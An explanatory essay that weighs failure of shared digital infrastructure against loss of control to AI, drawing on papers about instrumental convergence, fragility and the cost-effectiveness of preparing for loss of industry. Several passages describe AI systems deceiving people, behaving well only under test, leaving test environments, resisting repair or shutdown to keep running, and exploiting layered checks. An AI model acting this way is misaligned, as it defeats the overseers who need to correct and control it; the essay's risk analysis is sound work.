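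3. Developers cannot write down what such a system will want, or reliably check what it will do. They train it on huge amounts of text and then reinforce behaviour they like, which may leave it with goals somewhat different from theirs. A capable system may also recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts.
4. Systems that are better than people at getting what they want will reshape the world to suit their own goals. They might kill people to prevent interference, or as a side effect of something else, such as cooling the planet so that data centres run more efficiently.

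The fourth step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove a theorem would both benefit from more computers and from not being switched off. The step does not require the AI to hate anyone or to be conscious. Kasirzadeh pairs this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and which implies that making an AI more intelligent would not by itself make it kinder.

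Extinction is only one of the possible outcomes in the case for existential risk from AI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes an earlier version of the argument, by Joseph Carlsmith, that ends in "permanent human disempowerment". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats this outcome separately from extinction. The permanence matters most, because people who could regain control could still shape their own future.

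Opinions differ on how soon any of this could happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect this within a decade. AI could speed up AI research and so improve faster and faster. A race between the United States and China could also lead both to neglect safety. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change much. Such delays would give people more time to prepare but would not correct an AI's goals.

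### The two arguments side by side

| | Failure of digital infrastructure | Loss of control to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does an adversary adapt? | Not in an accident, though human attackers do | Yes, the AI may anticipate attempts to stop it |
| Can people recover? | They have after every failure so far, though some data was lost for good | No, if the argument is right |
| What evidence exists? | Many real failures, none of them catastrophic | Experiments and reasoning, but no permanent loss of control |
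| How large is the worst case? | Mass deaths during a very long blackout, and possibly a lasting collapse | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Who can act? | Thousands of suppliers, operators and regulators | Mainly a few AI companies and the governments that regulate them |

Both arguments have stronger evidence for their early steps than for their last. Real outages provide plenty of evidence for the first two of the five steps from shared dependency to catastrophe, but none for the fifth. AI progress supports the first two steps of Linch's argument well, but nobody has yet seen a capable system permanently take control.

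The best recent survey of the experiments is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). It examined 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI hard to control, and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. Several experiments had found models deceiving people strategically, but often in artificial settings. The only two studies of whether models can copy themselves to other computers had opposite results. The evidence was slightly against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of what they are and where they are running.

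These studies tested models available up to mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about the most capable models of late 2026. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because a realistic test could be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents left test environments and entered other systems. These incidents show that control can fail outside a planned experiment, but not that the loss of control would be permanent.

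A long run of minor incidents would also be less useful as practice for a major one if the failing system were an adversary. Nothing in CrowdStrike's faulty file prevented engineers from deleting it, and the company could be fairly sure that its repair would work on the next machine. An AI that acted to keep itself running might hide its mistakes or prevent the repair.

### Manheim's fragile world

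*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) argues that civilisation could collapse without any single dangerous invention. It builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim adds that enough white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey balls (mixed ones) could also bring about a collapse, because each new technology relies on older ones and the whole system can weaken even if every step is taken carefully.

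The simplest case is a system that needs all of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

If a system needs all of its 100 parts to work, and each independently fails 1 per cent of the time, the system fails 63 per cent of the time. Real systems have spares, but Manheim, like Raghavan and Schneier, thinks companies have too little incentive to pay for them, since a company can lose no more than it owns.

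According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Manheim names three assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

- In at least one critical system, such as farming or communications, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience.
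- Society never becomes so rich that it can easily afford spare capacity everywhere.
- Weaknesses remain hard to find, so some failures still come as a surprise.

A collapse also requires that people be unable to go back to simpler methods. A modern farm may have scrapped its old equipment, and the workers who knew how to use it may have retired. Failures must be rare enough that systems become far too complex to replace before one occurs. Finally, the failures have to spread from system to system or have a single cause. This happened on a small scale after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, when carmakers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

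Moderate spending on reliability can be dangerous because it makes failures less frequent, so companies build larger and more tightly connected systems before anything goes wrong. By this reasoning, the frequent outages of recent years are partly reassuring.

Manheim thinks dangers such as a malicious superintelligence get more attention because they are easy to understand and picture, while many interacting failures are hard to describe and harder to estimate. That is probably true, but a neglected risk may still be small. Some of Bostrom's remedies would not reduce fragility. Better policing can stop someone who wants to use a dangerous technology, but it would not stop ordinary people from making systems fragile to save money. Manheim would put more research into technologies that make systems resilient.

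The word "indefinitely" makes the hypothesis easier to defend than it first appears, because even a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over 1,000 years and eventually approaches certainty. The evidence is mixed on the more interesting claim, that the risk keeps rising. Manheim acknowledges that modern computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to survive faults, but adds that they survive only the faults their designers expected. Amazon's support centre failed in this way in October 2025, when AWS had prepared for an account system that stopped responding but not for one that gave invalid responses. On the other hand, AI tools that find flaws cheaply could eventually make the third assumption false.

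### Hazards, vulnerabilities and slow-building AI risk

Arnscheidt and colleagues, who draw on Manheim's work, reject the habit of listing catastrophic risks one by one. They separate a hazard, the triggering event, from a vulnerability, which determines how much damage the hazard does. A process they call amplification can then turn modest damage into much greater damage. The container ship *Ever Given*'s blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 cost billions of dollars in lost trade because so much shipping relied on one route.

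On this view, advanced AI is a hazard, while dependence on a few clouds and power grids is mainly a vulnerability that could make many hazards worse, including AI. It is therefore partly a mistake to ask which is the greater danger. A faulty update is also a hazard, but it does serious damage only because so many services share the component it breaks.

Kasirzadeh, writing about AI risk, connects the two arguments by distinguishing *decisive* from *accumulative* risks. Linch's argument describes a decisive risk, in which one extremely capable system causes an abrupt catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, none of them existential, until society is so weak that an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

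A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the second kind. AI-made propaganda has destroyed trust in the news, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals can launch attacks from millions of insecure household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets. People no longer believe official instructions, riots spread, and governments busy with crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario involves no superintelligence, and nobody has planned the whole sequence.

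*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, AI disruption alone would be enough to make people lose control if they wanted a steady supply of food and could no longer get it, even if no AI had gained control.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread across the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered. The 2040 scenario therefore has the same weakness as the infrastructure argument. It covers how the blackouts begin and spread in much more detail than why people could never restore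 the power.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk is more useful for deciding who should act. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI development, similar to the treaties that limit nuclear weapons, and that accumulative risk needs many regulators, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds. Financial supervisors already do something close to the latter with cloud suppliers.

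### Where should the next dollar go?

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares spending on AI safety research with spending on preparation for a catastrophe that stops electricity and therefore most industry. The causes it considers include extreme solar storms, nuclear explosions that destroy electronics, coordinated cyberattacks and severe pandemics.

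They proposed that governments spend roughly $30 million planning how to feed and house people without industry, rather than protect the power grid, which they thought would cost about $100 billion worldwide. About $5 million of the $30 million would pay for ten powerful shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers with their own power supplies, enough for 80 per cent of the world's people to reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The stations would broadcast instructions for treating water, making hand tools and turning cars into animal-drawn carts.

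The researchers built two versions of their model. David Denkenberger supplied many of the numbers for the first, and the audience at a 2018 conference of effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with limited money) supplied others. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, chose the numbers for the second. These are the average values for a worldwide loss of industry:

| Input | Denkenberger and audience | Sandberg |
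|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe each year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 40% | 3% |
| Years that the preparation remains useful | 25 | 20 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives a rough estimate of the benefit. In Sandberg's version it is 0.0009 × 0.07 × 0.03 × 20, or about 0.004 per cent of humanity's potential. In the other it is about 0.5 per cent, more than 100 times as much. The two versions differ most in how much they assume preparation would help, which is hard to test before a catastrophe.

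The full model runs 32,000 times, drawing each value from a range, and also includes catastrophes that stop a tenth of the world's industry. For comparison, the researchers adapted an earlier model of AI safety research and estimated the value of one more dollar after the world had spent $3 billion. They assumed that the value of an extra dollar for either cause falls in inverse proportion to the total already spent.

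| Money for preparation | Value relative to AI safety, Denkenberger and audience | Value relative to AI safety, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 5,000 times (over 99% sure to be better) | 20 times (99%) |
| Average over the whole programme | 100 times (95%) | 0.2 times (76%) |
| The last dollar | 20 times (88%) | 0.05 times (50%) |

In the middle row for Sandberg, preparation is the better choice in 76 per cent of cases, but AI safety has five times the average value because AI research achieves an enormous amount in a few cases. For maximising the average, the relevant figure is the first number in each cell, not the percentage.

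The table therefore strongly supports only the cheapest preparations. The researchers estimated that people had spent less than $100,000 on them so far. Both versions support starting, but if value falls in inverse proportion to spending, the 20-fold advantage in one disappears at a total of about $2 million, whereas the 5,000-fold advantage in the other lasts until about $500 million.

Denkenberger and colleagues tested the result by making the most important inputs pessimistic together. It took seven such changes in the first version, and four in Sandberg's, before the next dollar did more good in AI safety. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on any single number, but it could still reflect the biases of the people who chose the inputs. The audience members who gave estimates had just heard a presentation on the subject. The authors work on preparing for the loss of industry,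 though they point out that two of the four have also published on AI safety.

Several inputs are now out of date. The 2021 paper describes AI as "narrow", able to do only one task, such as playing *Jeopardy!*. Today's general-purpose models write software and carry out long tasks, so a catastrophe from AI could come much sooner than the researchers had reason to expect. They also argued that preparation was more urgent because a solar storm could strike in any year, but this contrast with AI is now weaker.

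Both spending totals are also old. If people have now spent $1 million on preparing for the loss of industry, the next dollar is worth a tenth as much as in 2021, and Sandberg's ratio of 20 falls to 2. If AI safety spending has also doubled to $6 billion, the ratio rises to 4. If recent progress then makes AI safety research ten times as valuable, the ratio drops to 0.4. Any of these changes is plausible, so the 2021 result is no longer enough to decide which cause should get the next dollar, though it remains a reasonable argument for spending a few million dollars on plans and radios.

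### Is infrastructure failure likelier but smaller?

This is clearly true of ordinary outages. Failures that cost billions of dollars have happened several times since 2017, and none came close to ending human control of the future. The comparison is much less certain if only catastrophes count.

Denkenberger and colleagues' average rates imply a 9 to 26 per cent chance that the world loses most of its industry within a century. Multiplying that chance by the share of humanity's potential that would be lost gives an expected loss of 0.6 to 4 per cent of that potential. Those numbers would make the risk comparable to that from AI, but they cover every cause from solar storms to nuclear war. The researchers knew of no quantitative estimate for a coordinated cyberattack or the loss of the internet. Faults in shared software probably account for a small part of the total, because they would rarely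 destroy equipment.

Neither risk can be calculated from a record of past catastrophes, and the AI risk will probably change from year to year as AI becomes more capable. The evidence supports only the claim that infrastructure failures are more common than AI failures at the sizes people have already seen. It is unknown whether they are also more likely than AI to kill hundreds of millions of people.

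### Could a collapse be permanent?

An infrastructure failure could be existential if people never managed to rebuild. Denkenberger and colleagues think the loss of industry is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they give several reasons why civilisation might not recover. Earlier generations have used up the most accessible fossil fuels, the climate may become less stable, and survivors may lose technical knowledge. A long collapse would also leave people exposed to a natural disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption, that an industrial society could survive.

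Arnscheidt and colleagues call this kind of danger latent risk, because it matters only once a catastrophe has happened. They mention that a scattered population might become too small to cooperate and then die out. They also point out that survivors, unlike earlier societies, could take metal from ruined cities instead of mining it.

*Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a weaker version of Manheim's hypothesis, in which collapse is not inevitable, but rebuilding even once would be very difficult and humanity might have to do it several times. If each recovery had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of five recoveries in a row would be only 59 per cent. The odds would be worse if each collapse used up more resources.

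These arguments apply to the loss of industry for many years, not to a failed cloud provider. After a software fault, people would still have factories, mines, books and engineers. Denkenberger and colleagues also calculate that farming without industry could grow enough food for everyone, though distributing it would be difficult. An existential catastrophe is therefore possible if a worldwide blackout destroys equipment, but the case for one after a digital fault is very weak unless something else prevents repair. A war that began during the outage could prevent it, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

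### Would stronger infrastructure protect people from AI?

Boyd, a New Zealand researcher, argued in comments on the same forum that many routes from AI to extinction pass through some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a global infrastructure failure. Boyd would therefore spread funding across these dangers in case attempts to make AI safe fail. If an AI, or a person using one, attacked the power grid, then local grids, spare transformers and stored food would save lives whatever the attacker's motive.

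The main objection is that engineers build most of these defences for accidents. If three independent checks each catch 90 per cent of faults, a random fault gets past all three one time in 1,000. An attacker who can try 1,000 different faults without being stopped has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who understands the checks may need only one attempt. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records a more general version of this reasoning, that a vastly more intelligent system could predict what people will do and exploit it. Using several AI models as guards might not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

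This objection is convincing if the threat is a system far more capable than all its opponents. Such a system could attack the spare transformers first, or wait until people depended on it to run them. The objection is less convincing if the threat is a system with limited access, criminals who use AI, or the gradual decline that Kasirzadeh describes. Those threats seem more likely to arrive first, and a defence that only slows them could still give people time to respond.

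Defences also differ in how easily an attacker can reach them. An AI could corrupt an online backup in seconds, but removing printed medical records from thousands of hospitals or hand tools from farms would be much harder. The preparations least connected to networks are therefore the most useful against an adversary, and they are often cheap.

Preparations for living without electricity might even make it possible to stop a rogue AI. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people could deliberately cut off the world's electricity to do this. At present that would probably cause mass starvation, so governments would hesitate, and an AI could count on that. If people could live without electricity for a few months, the threat to cut the power would be more credible. But governments would still have to agree to act together, and do so before the AI had secured its own power supply.
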